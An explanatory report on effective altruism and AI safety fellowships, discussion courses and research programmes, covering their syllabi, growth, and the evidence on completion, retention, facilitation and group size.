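# Fellowships and reading groups as a route into effective altruism and longtermist research: what the evidence shows

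## What the programmes are and how they run

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, and then act on what they find. Some work on global poverty, others on farm animals, pandemics or artificial intelligence, and they disagree about how to divide money and effort between these causes. Many give special weight to existential risks (x-risks), which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Philosophers often use the word for a stronger claim, such as the thesis in the Global Priorities Institute's syllabus *Global Priorities Research* (2022) that the long-term effects of our acts usually determine what we ought to do now. People can worry about x-risk without accepting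 either version, since a catastrophe that ended humanity would also kill everyone alive today.

Since the late 2010s, EA groups and AI safety organisations have recruited through cohort programmes, which take a group of people through a fixed schedule together. Organisers call this field-building, meaning efforts to increase the number or quality of people working on a problem. They use the word "fellowship" for two very different kinds of cohort programme.

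One type of programme is the discussion course, which is part-time and combines set readings with weekly conversation. A facilitator, often a recent graduate of the same course, leads each group. *Introductory fellowship*, a topic guide entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main online forum, gives a typical length of 6 to 10 weeks and a typical group size of 3 to 10 people. In autumn 2025, UChicago EA asked participants in its *Introductory Fellowship* for an hour of discussion and one to two hours of reading or video each week for six weeks, a total of 12 to 18 hours.

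The other is the research fellowship, a mentored programme, usually full-time and paid, in which participants do research for weeks or months. MATS, which places people with AI safety researchers, offers its summer 2027 fellows a $19,200 stipend, computing worth $24,000, and free housing and food from 1 June to 20 August.

The programmes share the name "fellowship" partly because it sounds prestigious. Elmore explained in *Harvard's Agathon Career Fellowship* that at Harvard the word implies only an application and several compulsory meetings, and that EA organisers used it as often as they could because it looked better on a résumé than "club" or "reading group". An EA fellowship listed on a CV may therefore mean a dozen evenings or a summer of supervised research.

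### From the poster to the last session

Campus groups advertise much as other student societies do, but a little more formally. For a four-session career-planning course in autumn 2018, Elmore and two other Harvard organisers put up posters in buildings that graduate students used and sent three nearly identical emails, the last on the night of the deadline. They deliberately kept the tone official, set firm dates and required applicants to be free for every session. The application form asked people to state a strong opinion and then argue the opposite as if they held it. Forty-four people applied for what became a group of 15. The organisers first agreed on the clear acceptances and rejections, then filled the remaining places to mix schools, subjects and stages of study. Elmore later regretted advertising the course as help in finding a career that suited the applicant, because the sessions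 turned rather quickly to careers that do the most good.

Other groups ask less of applicants. Columbia EA (2025) advertised a six-minute application form and promised decisions the day after the deadline. At Vanderbilt University, the Arete Fellowship Team (2020) judged essay answers without looking at names, and used class year, diversity and demonstrated interest only to break ties.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports EA groups, also runs courses of its own. Its *Intro to effective altruism* lasts eight weeks. Each week, participants prepare for about two hours and then join a 90-minute online discussion in groups of four to eight, with a facilitator. CEA staff drafted the published syllabus and revised it after comments from facilitators and subject experts. They concede in *Introduction to Effective Altruism* that other people would have drawn up a different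 one.

In Week 1, participants read about habits of thought, including scope sensitivity (recognising that saving a billion lives matters far more than saving ten), weighing trade-offs, and the "scout mindset" (trying to find out what is true instead of defending what one already believes). Week 2 covers global poverty and the claim that some charities do many times more good than others. For the exercise, participants estimate their lifetime income and work out what a tenth of it would achieve at three charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. They then choose one of the three to receive a hypothetical $1,000.

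In week 3, participants consider whether animals deserve moral concern. The readings include an excerpt from *Animal Liberation* (1975) and an introduction to expected value, a way of weighing each possible outcome by its probability. Participants also write a short letter trying to change the mind of an imagined friend from the past, who is decent by the standards of the time but complicit in slavery or another wrong that was accepted then.

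Week 4 covers existential risk under the heading "Our final century?". The main reading is a chapter of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the subject, and the worked example is a human-made pandemic worse than COVID-19. Participants learn to compare problems by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few people are working on them) and tractability (how much extra work would help).

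The syllabus introduces longtermism in week 5. Participants read the first chapter of *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's case for the view, and an essay called "Why I am probably not a longtermist". In one exercise, they decide whether they would save 100 people today by burying toxic waste that will kill thousands in 200 years, and whether their answer would change if the deaths were 2,000 years away. They are told to accept the premise and not look for loopholes. The syllabus lists impartiality as a key concept in both week 3 and week 5, and both times defines it as discounting people by location, time or species only if those factors are morally relevant. Participants who have accepted the argument for impartiality towards distant strangers, and then towards chickens, meet it a third time for people not yet born. Anyone who resists longtermism then has to explain why time is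 different, and the toxic-waste exercise makes that harder.

Week 6 covers artificial intelligence. The readings in EA Forum's *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)* include a survey of expert forecasts, an overview of AI governance from a longtermist perspective, and an essay on "s-risks", possible futures with suffering on an enormous scale. In week 7 participants read some of the strongest criticisms of the material so far. In week 8 they list their main uncertainties about their own careers and plan ways to test them.

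The standard course is a general introduction to EA with a block on existential risk in the middle. The online edition, *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook* on the EA Forum, lists a reading time for each of the eight weeks, for a total of just under 11 hours. The existential risk block, weeks 4 to 6, takes 212 minutes, about a third of the total. The longest single week is on poverty (130 minutes), followed by the week on criticisms (105 minutes). A graduate who goes to work on malaria has therefore used the course as its designers intended.

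Graduates of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s course can join a Slack workspace of more than 1,400 alumni, and Chicago's graduates become eligible for a regional retreat. Completion means meeting a course's own attendance requirement, which varies. CEA's follow-on course, the *In-Depth EA Program*, requires attending seven of eight sessions. Retention means still taking part in the community, or working in the field, at a stated time after the programme.

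### How the format spread

Harvard's undergraduate EA group had run some kind of fellowship since about 2012, without much central organisation. In the summer of 2018 it rebuilt the course, named it Arete after a Greek word for excellence, and packaged the materials for other groups to use. *EA syllabi and teaching materials* lists an Arete fellowship at MIT that same autumn, and within a year Duke, Stanford and several other universities had their own. Yale's group already ran a fellowship and collaborated with Harvard's. Some of the wording was copied too. Vanderbilt's 2020 application opened with a passage on smallpox eradication, the abolitionist movement, germ theory and the Green Revolution, and Harvard College Effective Altruism was still recruiting with almost the same words in autumn 2025.

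The courses moved online because of the pandemic. Yale ran a virtual fellowship in the summer of 2020, and Stanford had one too. In July 2021 the organisers of EA Virtual Programs, CEA's online courses, announced that a new round would start every month. That November Ashley Lin, who had entered EA through Stanford's virtual course, complained in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* (2021) that organisers had settled on eight weeks of small-group discussion and stopped looking for anything more immersive.

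CEA revised the shared curriculum in August 2022. In *New intro fellowship program curriculum for groups* (2022), Jesse Rothman explained that the new version gave more room to core concepts and relatively less to particular causes, and encouraged groups to start from it and make any changes deliberately. A common syllabus saves a student organiser weeks of work, but it may also lead to homogenisation, in which a field's people, beliefs or research topics become more alike.

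The AI safety course grew out of a discussion group in Cambridge that mixed experienced people with newcomers and served neither well. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to write a structured curriculum. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried it in early 2021. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) reports that an online round that summer had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

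Ngo's course began with risks from AI, which CEA's course reaches only in week 6. Participants spent the first three weeks on what AGI might be, why it might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and how that could end in catastrophe. They then spent three weeks on technical research and one on governance, and presented their own projects about a month later. *AI Governance Course* describes an 11-week companion course on policy. The people who had run the Cambridge course then set up a separate organisation, BlueDot Impact, to work only on courses.

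Research fellowships grew up alongside. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) was the first home of MATS, originally a scholarship programme in machine learning and alignment theory. MATS has operated since late 2021|

MATS's cohorts have grown quickly. Its *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the first full-scale round. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs three-month fellowships on policy questions, each with a supervised project and a seminar series. ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal in London offer similar programmes.

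### Present scale, and the move away from EA as the entrance

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reports in *CEA is growing again* that its online courses had 769 graduates in 2025, up from 561 in 2024. About 700 more people finished introductory fellowships at groups that CEA supports, and another 235 did so in a pilot scheme for universities. The total is roughly 1,700 for the year, though some people may be counted twice and groups outside CEA's schemes are not included.

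Among the research programmes, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest round so far (MATS, *Summer 2026*), up from 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025 (MATS, *Summer 2025*). GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of fellows that year as 74 in one place and 81 in another, and both figures mean more than 200 applications per fellow. GovAI expected to host about 100 fellows in 2026.

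BlueDot Impact, which recruits directly into AI safety, is now the largest course provider by number of participants. By November 2026 it had more than 10,000 alumni across its courses on AI and biosecurity, each of which takes 25 to 40 hours over one week or several. It also makes grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs to work in the field. On its front page, it invites visitors to build a career in AI safety and does not mention effective altruism, though it began with reading groups in Cambridge and a course run by the EA group there.

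Student groups have made the same shift. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week introductory reading group with no work outside the meetings. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, will consider people for membership if they have finished a BlueDot course instead of its own. Existential risk also has a separate introductory course. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* presents longtermism as one of several responses to such risks and warns against relying on it too heavily.

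CEA's courses also grew in 2025, after two years of declining engagement with most of its programmes, so the direct route has not simply replaced the older one. Recruits who take the direct route have read different material, however. Someone can come in through BlueDot or MIT without ever having compared funding malaria nets with fighting factory farming, or having accepted any claim about the moral standing of future people.

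### What would have happened anyway

CEA's donors pay for its free course, the Centre for Effective Altruism explains, because many participants "go on to have a greater impact than they would have otherwise". The last four words carry the whole claim. A list of graduates in good jobs cannot support it, because some of those graduates were on their way already. What matters is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the programme. For entry into a field:

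**counterfactual effect = share of participants who enter the field − share of the same participants who would have entered anyway**

Suppose 100 people take a course and 20 of them are working in AI safety three years later. If 15 would have got there anyway, the effect is 5 percentage points, or five people, although the organisers can truthfully report 20. Organisers can count the 20 by keeping in touch with alumni. Researchers have to estimate the 15 from people who did not take part, because nobody can observe what the participants would have done without the course.

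Admissions make the estimate harder. Picking the keenest applicants will probably raise both shares, so the course will look more successful even if it changed no one's path. This is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes caused by who applied or got in rather than by the programme. EA Netherlands (2026) found that many participants in its earlier cohorts had spent more than 50 hours on EA material before signing up, and reasoned that they would probably have found the community eventually. Its recent participants are mostly new to EA, which leaves more room for the course to make a difference. But its effect still depends on how many of them go on to do something, and newcomers may be more likely to drift away.

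A programme can also speed up an entry that would have happened later. Suppose ten of the 100 participants start work in the field in 2026 instead of 2028 because of the programme. A survey in 2027 would show an effect of 10 percentage points, and a survey in 2029 would show none. The field would have gained 20 person-years of work but no additional people. One facilitator quoted by CEA credits its online programmes with leading to a more impactful career "sooner". If the important decisions about AI will be made within a few years, two extra years of a researcher's time may be worth nearly as much as a new recruit, though they are worth less for a slower problem. A study that surveys alumni only once, a year after they finish, cannot distinguish earlier entry from additional recruits.

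## How many participants finish and how many stay

To estimate what a programme changed, organisers first need to know what its participants went on to do. Several programmes have published good attendance figures for the course itself. Records become much sparser soon after the last session, even though organisers have everyone's name and email address, so the figures that people quote for later years are based on much less data.

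### From application to first session

The German introductory course had 20, 25, 10, 70, 75 and 85 active participants in its six terms from winter 2020 to summer 2023. A few volunteers ran the first three terms alone and recall turning away about a fifth of applicants. In summer 2022 they began running the course with local groups, and the number of active participants rose from 10 to 70. The later rounds drew about 100 applications each, so roughly 15 to 25% of applicants never became active participants.

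Losses at this stage look similar elsewhere. At the University of the Philippines Diliman, 42 people signed up for the EA group's first course in early 2021 and 36 started it. Shen Javier, then the group's president, says the organisers accepted everyone who filled in the form and came to an interview, so the other six probably dropped out before the interview. BlueDot Impact offered places on its 2022 AI safety course to 342 of 450 applicants (76%), according to its *2022 AI Alignment course impact*, though some of those 342 may not have joined a discussion group.

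Some people accept a place and never attend. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Adam Jones (2024) reports BlueDot's average attendance with and without them. Professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, or 8.5 excluding those who never attended. The equivalent figures for undergraduates are 5.9 and 7.6. These averages imply that about 11% of professionals and 22% of undergraduates never attended, and this difference explains roughly half of the attendance gap between the two groups. A reminder before the first session may therefore improve undergraduate attendance as much as a better syllabus would.

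### Finishing the course

Of the 36 people who started at Diliman, 28 graduated, or 78%. That is 67% of the 42 who signed up. Javier reports that, of the other eight starters, four dropped out, two came to only one or two meetings, and two attended five of the ten weeks when the rule required six. If the group had offered those last two a make-up session, as another Philippine chapter did, the completion rate could have reached 83% with hardly any change in what people learned. One of the ten weeks was an outside conference that most participants did not qualify for, so in practice they had that week off.

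A year earlier, the national group, EA Philippines, ran an eight-week online course. Of the 31 people who signed up, 15 (48%) finished, compared with 67% of those who signed up at Diliman. The 2020 figures don't include how many people started, so the courses can't be compared by the share of starters who finished.

The most detailed attendance record comes from CEA's online introductory course. *Cost-effectiveness of The Introductory EA Program*, an EA Forum post, reproduces the counts from CEA's public dashboard for the round of September 2023. In that round 140 people attended at least one of the eight sessions. Adding up the counts from the top shows how many would have passed under any given attendance rule:

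| Minimum sessions attended | People | Share of the 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 100% |
| 2 | 125 | 89% |
| 3 | 109 | 78% |
| 4 | 91 | 65% |
| 5 | 73 | 52% |
| 6 | 57 | 41% |
| 7 | 42 | 30% |
| 8 | 17 | 12% |

Of the 140 people in CEA's round, 65% finished if attending half the sessions counts as finishing, but 30% did under the seven-of-eight rule that CEA sets for its follow-on course. Diliman required participants to attend 60% of the weeks, which means five sessions in an eight-session course. By that standard, 52% of CEA's participants finished, compared with 78% of Diliman's. Applying the same rule to both courses narrows the gap from 48 percentage points to 26. Diliman interviewed applicants and made the course the way to join the group, and either could explain the remaining gap.

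People left CEA's course at a steady rate. Between 15 and 18 people attended exactly one session, and the same was true of each total up to six, so no single week stands out as the point where people left. These are totals per person, though, so someone who attended four sessions may have come every other week. The average was 4.7 sessions, a little over half the course.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's own figures from two years earlier are consistent with this. Its *CEA Groups Q4 21 and Q1 22 update* reports attrition of around 30% on its online programmes. Staff then introduced a stricter standard under which people had to submit a write-up for any session they missed, and between 20% and 55% met it. The attrition figure alone would suggest that about 70% of participants completed the course.

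Completion rates depend heavily on the measure used. In BlueDot's March 2024 round, the drop-out rate averaged 17%, which implies that 83% stayed, but only 71% attended the eighth session, 36% submitted a project, and 30% missed no more than one session. Any of these figures could reasonably be reported as the share who finished. The choice of measure also affects whether retention seems to have improved in the next round. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro*, attendance at session eight fell to 67% while project submissions rose to 50%, after staff had lengthened the course by a week and changed how they supported projects.

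Dropout also varied with how participants found the course, though the numbers are small. Jones found that a third of the people who joined through LinkedIn advertisements dropped out, compared with 7% of those who found the course through a search engine. But advertising doesn't seem to attract uncommitted people everywhere. At Diliman, about $20 of Facebook advertising brought in ten sign-ups. Eight of those people started and seven graduated.

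We can't calculate a completion rate without knowing how many people started. In CEA's pilot scheme for new university groups in autumn 2021, 105 students finished a course at seven universities, an average of 15 per group. That could be nearly everyone who enrolled or a third of them. Claims about what happens afterwards can also leave out people who didn't finish. BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. If half of those who start a course graduate, and none of the others find such a role, the figure for starters would be 12.5%.

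### What finishing is worth

Completion is easy to count, but it shouldn't be treated as the goal, because people who don't finish can still stay involved. Ashley Lin, who criticised the eight-week format in 2021, was not sure her cohort at Stanford ever finished, because people got busy. Most completion records would count her as a dropout, but a retreat some months later kept her interested, and she went on to help run the course at the University of Pennsylvania.

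Lin also saw some benefit in people leaving, because participants who are not very interested, or who only want to promote a cause of their own, tend to stop attending a weekly course, and the discussion improves for everyone else. If she is right, an organiser who raises the completion rate by making it awkward to leave could end up with a worse course. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes an Australian course in technical AI safety that took a deposit of A$150 from each participant and paid back A$165 to those who attended ten of the 14 sessions and completed a project. A deposit gives people a reason to attend even if the sessions are poor, so a high completion rate in such a course is weaker evidence that participants valued it.

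All 19 people who completed that course filled in its final survey, but the survey did not cover anyone who dropped out. Diliman's score of 9.43 out of 10 for likelihood to recommend has the same limitation, since it comes from the completion survey.

To check whether people had learned anything, CEA included multiple-choice questions in the exit survey for its introductory course. In late 2021, between 40% and 50% of respondents got at least nine of ten right. Staff took this as a sign that the course was conveying its ideas reasonably accurately. But CEA didn't test participants at the start, so we can't tell how much they already knew.

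### The next step with the group

Organisers pay most attention to what participants do in the first weeks after a course, and most organisers judge success at this point by new volunteers. Five of Diliman's participants joined the group's executive board, which is 14% of those who started and 18% of those who graduated. This is a good result for a group only a few months old, though a new group has posts to fill and few people to take them. Three participants were already on the board during the course, and Javier does not say whether they are among the five.

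EA Philippines tracked more kinds of involvement after its course. Among the 15 graduates, an organiser credited the course with a new president for one student chapter, another member of that chapter's core team, two people who pledged to give away part of their income, and three volunteers who worked an hour or two a week. These could be anywhere from three to seven people, since the same person could be counted more than once. The organiser left out two other volunteers, judging that they would have volunteered anyway. Excluding them is right for estimating the course's effect, but a retention figure should count everyone who stayed, including these two.

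About 20 people in Germany went on to a national retreat, roughly a quarter of a term's 75 or 85 participants. Of the 40 participants who filled in the final feedback form, 90% had taken or planned to take at least one further step in the community, such as going to a local event, applying to a conference or joining the national Slack. Even if all 36 followed through, they would be less than half of all participants, because about half never returned the form. Some non-respondents will also have stayed involved, but it seems unlikely that 90% of them did.

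The German organisers also asked applicants how likely they were to dedicate their careers to doing good. The average was 4.18 out of 5 on the application and 4.12 on the final form. One might expect the average to rise even if the course had no effect, because the least committed people had left. But applicants have a reason to sound keen, and an average of 4.18 left little room for a rise. The organisers planned to add a follow-up survey after three months.

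The Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) yearly totals cover many more people, but they can't be used to work out how many graduates stay. CEA counted everyone who reached each level of involvement that year, and did not follow one set of people from level to level. In 2025 the groups in its pilot university programme had 638 people at introductory events, 235 graduates and 84 "highly engaged" members. Its larger support scheme for groups had about 1,500 people at introductory events and 275 highly engaged members. In the pilot, the number of highly engaged members was 36% of the number of graduates, but those 84 members may include organisers and students who took the course years before, or never took it. In a group with many older members, that ratio could be high in a year when none of the new graduates stayed.

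### A year later, and the 10% figure

Organisers often repeat that about 10% of the people who start an introductory course stay involved. A student organiser at Tufts University wrote on the EA Forum that only 2–10% of starters engage with EA afterwards, and argued for trying a four-day retreat instead. Asked by a reader for the source, the organiser cited remarks by organisers at Stanford and Harvard. The figures varied with the person asked and their definition of retention, but 10% came up most often.

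So the figure is a summary of conversations, with no fixed date, definition of "engage" or list of names. Experienced organisers may still be roughly right, since they see who comes back in the autumn. They will notice people who take on a role in the group but miss others, such as a graduate who moves to another city and joins the group there, or one who never attends another meeting but takes a job in biosecurity. Cian Mullarkey of CEA thought that groups generally know when a member has benefited a lot, because they see what the person goes on to do and there are few such stories. Organisers' memories are reliable for these successes but are little help in tracking the people who quietly left.

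The short-term figures are consistent with 10% after a year, but they would fit 5% or 20% just as well. A quarter of German participants went to a retreat soon after the course, and 14% of Diliman's starters ended up on the board, so 10% after a year would mean a fairly ordinary rate of loss.

One of the people planning the first introductory course of EA for Jews reasoned that if 90–98% of participants never engage again, the movement should consider investing less in the format. That conclusion does not follow from the retention rate alone, because the courses take little staff and facilitator time per participant. *Cost-effectiveness of The Introductory EA Program* estimates that one round of CEA's online course takes 415 hours of that time. If 10% of the 140 people who attended were still involved a year later, that would be about 30 hours of work for each person who stayed. At 2% it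 would be almost 150 hours. Either amount might be well spent on a future researcher and poorly spent on someone who comes to a social once a term, and both are harder to justify if those people would have got involved anyway.

To measure properly how many participants stay involved, a group would need to list everyone who attended the first session and decide in advance what counts as involvement and when to check. For example, it could count people who took part in at least two EA activities, or worked or volunteered for an organisation in the field, between the ninth and fifteenth month. It would then look for everyone on the list, including those who dropped out in week two, and report separately how many it could not find. Attendance sheets and public job histories are better for this than a questionnaire, because people who have lost interest in EA are less likely to fill one in.

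A single campus has too few participants for a precise estimate of how many stay. If four of Diliman's 36 starters were still involved after a year, the rate would be 11%, but that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 25%. If 30 of 300 were still involved, the range would narrow to about 7–14%, enough to rule out the bottom of the range that the Tufts organiser gave. CEA's online course takes 300 people in a few rounds, so it has enough participants, and the obstacle is following them up. In early 2026 CEA was only starting to build an internal monitoring and evaluation team, and the new staff member responsible named career changes and donations as a top priority.

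### After several years

Over a longer period, "dropping out" can mean several things. Some people stop going to EA events but keep their job in AI safety. Others leave the job but still give a tenth of their income. People in the movement use "value drift" to mean caring less about the goals themselves, which may happen while someone is still in the job. Measuring only event attendance will therefore overstate the loss to the field, and job titles alone will miss people who have left but still donate.

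People also come back. One participant in a 2015 summer programme run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, first heard of EA there and left with a poor impression of it. He found donating 10% of one's income weird and preferred the people he met from the rationality community, which overlaps with EA and focuses on clear thinking. He then started a rationality group in Spain, kept talking to effective altruists and eventually joined them, though someone checking after six months would have counted him as lost.

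Annual totals don't show how many people join and leave. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) counted about 3,900 people who were starting to take substantial action on EA principles in 2024 and 4,900 in 2025. This increase could mean that 1,000 people arrived and nobody left, or that a third of the 2024 group left and 2,300 new people arrived. Many people are counted because they attended one of CEA's main conferences, and CEA acknowledges that someone can skip a year and still be highly engaged.

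Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has studied dropout using the EA Survey, a questionnaire for people in the community, and Joey Savoie has studied value drift in a small sample. Such studies start with people who were already involved in EA, so their dropout rates do not apply to everyone who signs up for a course, most of whom never become that involved. The studies also have two problems that bias their estimates in opposite directions.

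Survivorship bias makes dropout look lower than it is. Suppose 100 people joined in 2021 and 60 of them had left by 2026. A survey that spreads through newsletters and local groups might reach 30 of the 40 who stayed and three of the 60 who left. The dropout rate among those 33 respondents would be 9%, although the true rate is 60%. Asking current members how long they have been involved leads to the same error because it excludes those who left.

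Researchers can avoid this by checking whether the people who answered an early survey also appear in a later one. But dropout will then look too high if everyone who can't be found is counted as having left. A researcher who works 60 hours a week on AI safety may well skip the later survey, and a student who graduates may lose the email address that would have linked the two sets of answers. Researchers should therefore report the result as a range. If 40 of 100 people answer the second survey and 20 of them are still involved, the true share lies between 20%, if none of the missing 60 are involved, and 80%, if all of them are.

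Estimating retention from a list of acquaintances avoids the problem of missing questionnaires, since one can usually find out what an old friend is doing now. But people remember colleagues who were around for years more easily than someone who came for one term, so a list drawn up from memory will probably understate how many people left.

Course providers could do better than any of these, because they have a complete list of participants from the day of enrolment. BlueDot followed up with the participants in its 2022 alignment course and compared how many worked on AI safety before and after, which measures careers more than involvement in a community.

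### One hundred applicants

The table combines these figures into a rough path from application to long-term involvement. It starts with 100 applicants to a course like Germany's, of whom 80 take part, the midpoint of the German course's two latest terms. The last row applies an assumed constant yearly dropout rate for four more years.

| Stage | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | Starting point |
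| Took part | 80 | Measured in Germany |
| Attended at least five of eight sessions | 42 | Measured in CEA's online course; assumed to hold here |
| Went to a retreat soon afterwards | 20 | Measured in Germany, for one term |
| Involved after one year | 8 | Assumed, from organisers' remarks (10% of participants) |
| Involved after five years | 3 | Assumed, with 20% leaving each year |

If only 10% leave each year, five people remain after five years instead of three, and if 30% leave, two remain. The share still involved after one year affects the result more. At the bottom of the range that the Tufts organiser gave, fewer than two of the 80 participants are still involved after a year, and probably no more than one after five. If the people who quote 10% for that share mean 10% of graduates, not of everyone who started, four participants are still involved after a year instead of eight.

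Organisers record completion most carefully, but it does not affect the last two rows, because the 10% applies to everyone who took part, whether or not they finished. If a group raised its completion rate from 50% to 80%, no one could say whether more people would still be involved in five years.

Not everyone in the last row came to EA through the course. Three of the Diliman participants had already spent more than 30 hours reading EA material when they applied, and most of them were on the board of another university's EA group.

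## Facilitators, group size and format

Organisers have tried to help participants learn more and stay longer by changing who leads the discussions, how many people are in each one, and how the hours are spread over days or weeks. They have published the results, but they nearly always changed several things in the same term, so the results are more useful for planning a course than for explaining why one worked.

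### What a facilitator does

Much of a facilitator's work happens before the call. In *How I facilitate* (2026), Chris Strahle of BlueDot Impact, who leads groups on biosecurity, describes reminding participants two days ahead to prepare and asking which exercise each of them has picked, so that they don't all choose the same one. Strahle also writes out answers in advance, because having a worked answer for comparison makes it much easier to challenge a participant's answer constructively.

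During the session, the facilitator's main job is to decide who speaks and for how long. Participants raise a virtual hand, and people who haven't spoken yet may go first. When someone has talked for a minute or two, Strahle raises a hand to signal that they have two more sentences or 30 seconds. If the speaker carries on, Strahle sums up the point and calls on the next person. For some exercises the group splits into breakout rooms, and Strahle moves between them on mute.

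Yale's organisers began putting a moderator in every breakout room after one participant was insensitive during an exercise on giving and another dropped out, according to the *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective*. They also let participants type questions into the chat and vote on which to discuss. This gave participants more say over the session, but they risked choosing something off-topic and missing an important question.

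### Training, selection and pay

In *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills*, the academics Saeri and Noetel teach facilitation as a cycle: ask a question, pause, pick someone to answer, listen, build on the answer, and summarise what people have said. They helped BlueDot revise its facilitator training in early 2023. The revised training had two 90-minute online sessions, a week apart, plus an hour or two of preparation. They then offered a similar course to 11 community organisers and staff of EA organisations in Australia and New Zealand, who practised by leading a discussion for about 15 minutes and getting feedback from the others.

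The trainees' confidence rose by about 0.5 on a five-point scale, most in managing participants and least in asking questions. Nine people filled in the first survey and seven the second, and Saeri and Noetel compared the two averages, so part of the rise could be due to two less confident people not answering again. Three months later, the trainees reported listening more actively and getting more participation at their events. All of this evidence comes from the facilitators, and the evaluation did not test whether people in their groups learned more or stayed longer.

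CEA asks less of its facilitators in advance. *Facilitating Virtual Programs*, the recruitment page for its online courses, lists an application form, a trial task with a recorded interview, and a 20-minute live interview that staff usually skip. Applicants must know the course material well; teaching experience helps but is not required. Those accepted attend a training session and work from a facilitator guide. CEA has let student organisers join this training before they run courses on their own campuses.

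BlueDot has changed its approach more. *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals* offered facilitators £800 each for the early 2022 round, but staff struggled to find enough good ones and messaged people they knew at the last minute. BlueDot described this shortage as a significant barrier to growth. By May 2024 it was recruiting Teaching Fellows, who worked half-time to full-time and led 5 to 10 groups each. Applicants had to lead a practice session with interviewers playing the participants. BlueDot expected the change to improve discussions as well as capacity, since people who lead several groups a week get a lot of practice. It still took ordinary facilitators for the same courses.

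BlueDot Impact's current job advertisement, *Facilitator*, puts most weight on expertise. Candidates need knowledge well beyond the curriculum and direct experience in the field, and BlueDot wants them to spot talented participants and help those participants find opportunities. BlueDot pays $250 a session for about five hours' work, or $50 an hour, and $150 a session for each additional group. CEA is trialling a stipend. A professional in Oxford would receive $847.73 for a first group and half that for each further one. Over eight weeks, at 2.5 to 4 hours a week, this is roughly $26 to $42 an hour for the first group. CEA's recruitment page gives no reason for the trial or for the pause in recruiting facilitators.

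Organisers disagree about how much a facilitator needs to know. Bluhm (2026), in *College students*, a post urging students to start summer courses, says the core skills are being friendly and asking thoughtful questions. Those may be enough for a first conversation about charity effectiveness, but someone considering a move into AI safety research will probably have questions that a facilitator who has only recently finished the course can't answer. Experts also have contacts, so if BlueDot's participants found jobs more often after it hired experts, the reason could be introductions to employers rather than the discussions.

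Local groups can copy much of BlueDot's method. In *Running versions of our courses* (2026), BlueDot offers them its facilitator exercises and session plans for free, though it won't run the training for them.

### Keeping the groups full

In 2022 BlueDot often did not know who had attended a session, because facilitators were able to report attendance on a form afterwards but mostly didn't. By 2024 participants logged in to each session with two clicks and ticked off each reading. Staff used these records to break up poorly attended groups so that the remaining participants would have engaged peers. BlueDot still disbands or reshuffles groups for this reason, and adjusts the facilitator's pay when it does.

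The Centre for Effective Altruism also has rules to keep attendance up. Its participants had often said that discussions were better when more people came. Under its *Attendance* policy, someone who misses three sessions can stay only if the facilitator agrees, and facilitators must tell staff when a group is down to three active members.

Small groups are more vulnerable to absences. Suppose each member comes to 75% of sessions, independently of the others. A group of four will then have two or fewer people present in about one session in four, compared with fewer than one in 200 for a group of eight. If poorly attended sessions also make people lose interest, a small group can collapse even if its members started out as keen as those in larger groups.

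Merging groups probably prevents some of those losses, but it also makes attendance figures harder to interpret. If staff report attendance only for the groups that remain, closing the groups with the lowest attendance will raise the average even if nobody attends more often.

Strahle has also recently become stricter about preparation, and now asks people who haven't done the reading to leave and reschedule. They used to sit in as silent listeners, but this still disrupted the session, and they often came unprepared again. The rule is easy for a provider with many parallel groups, because the participant can join another one that week, but a campus with a single group would lose someone from the discussion.

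### How many people per group

Stanford's EA group first ran its course as a single weekly discussion with 15 to 20 people. It then switched to small groups with two to five participants per organiser, and the organiser behind the change had most success with three. Attendance rose, more people did the reading, and participants made friends with the organisers. At three participants per organiser, a course of 15 to 20 people needs five to seven organisers, so each participant also got far more personal attention. Groups of three without an organiser might have done no better than the single large discussion.

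A reader who had worked on an online course for animal advocates asked for Stanford's attendance figures and worried that one departure from such a small group would demoralise the rest. The EA group at Northeastern University's London campus instead raised its groups from a maximum of six to between six and ten people. *Running a Project-Based Intro Fellowship* reports that discussion then flowed significantly better and more people joined in. Another organiser replied that groups of four to six had been much better than groups of six to eight, because people felt more comfortable and talked in more depth.

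These organisers may all be right about their own courses, since a group of eight can spend half the session in pairs. After reviewing recordings of its March 2024 course, BlueDot Impact found that participants in smaller groups wanted more whole-group discussion and those in larger groups wanted more breakouts. It now tells facilitators to adjust the mix of the two, and its current courses put about eight people in a group. In Yale's 2020 course, fifteen participants opened each session together and then split at random among four moderators, so most conversations had about four participants and nobody spent the whole summer with a quiet group or a weak moderator.

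### Summer courses

Yale's 2020 summer course, run online with organisers from McGill and Northeastern, had 95% attendance. Ten of the 12 participants from the three universities joined the boards of their EA groups, whereas Yale's course usually produced two or three board members. The organisers suggested several reasons for these results. It was the first summer of the pandemic, and students had time and wanted company. The organisers had accepted only 16 of 80 applicants. The groups at McGill and Northeastern were new and needed board members. The organisers also raised the idea of running a group, both in admission interviews and throughout the course.

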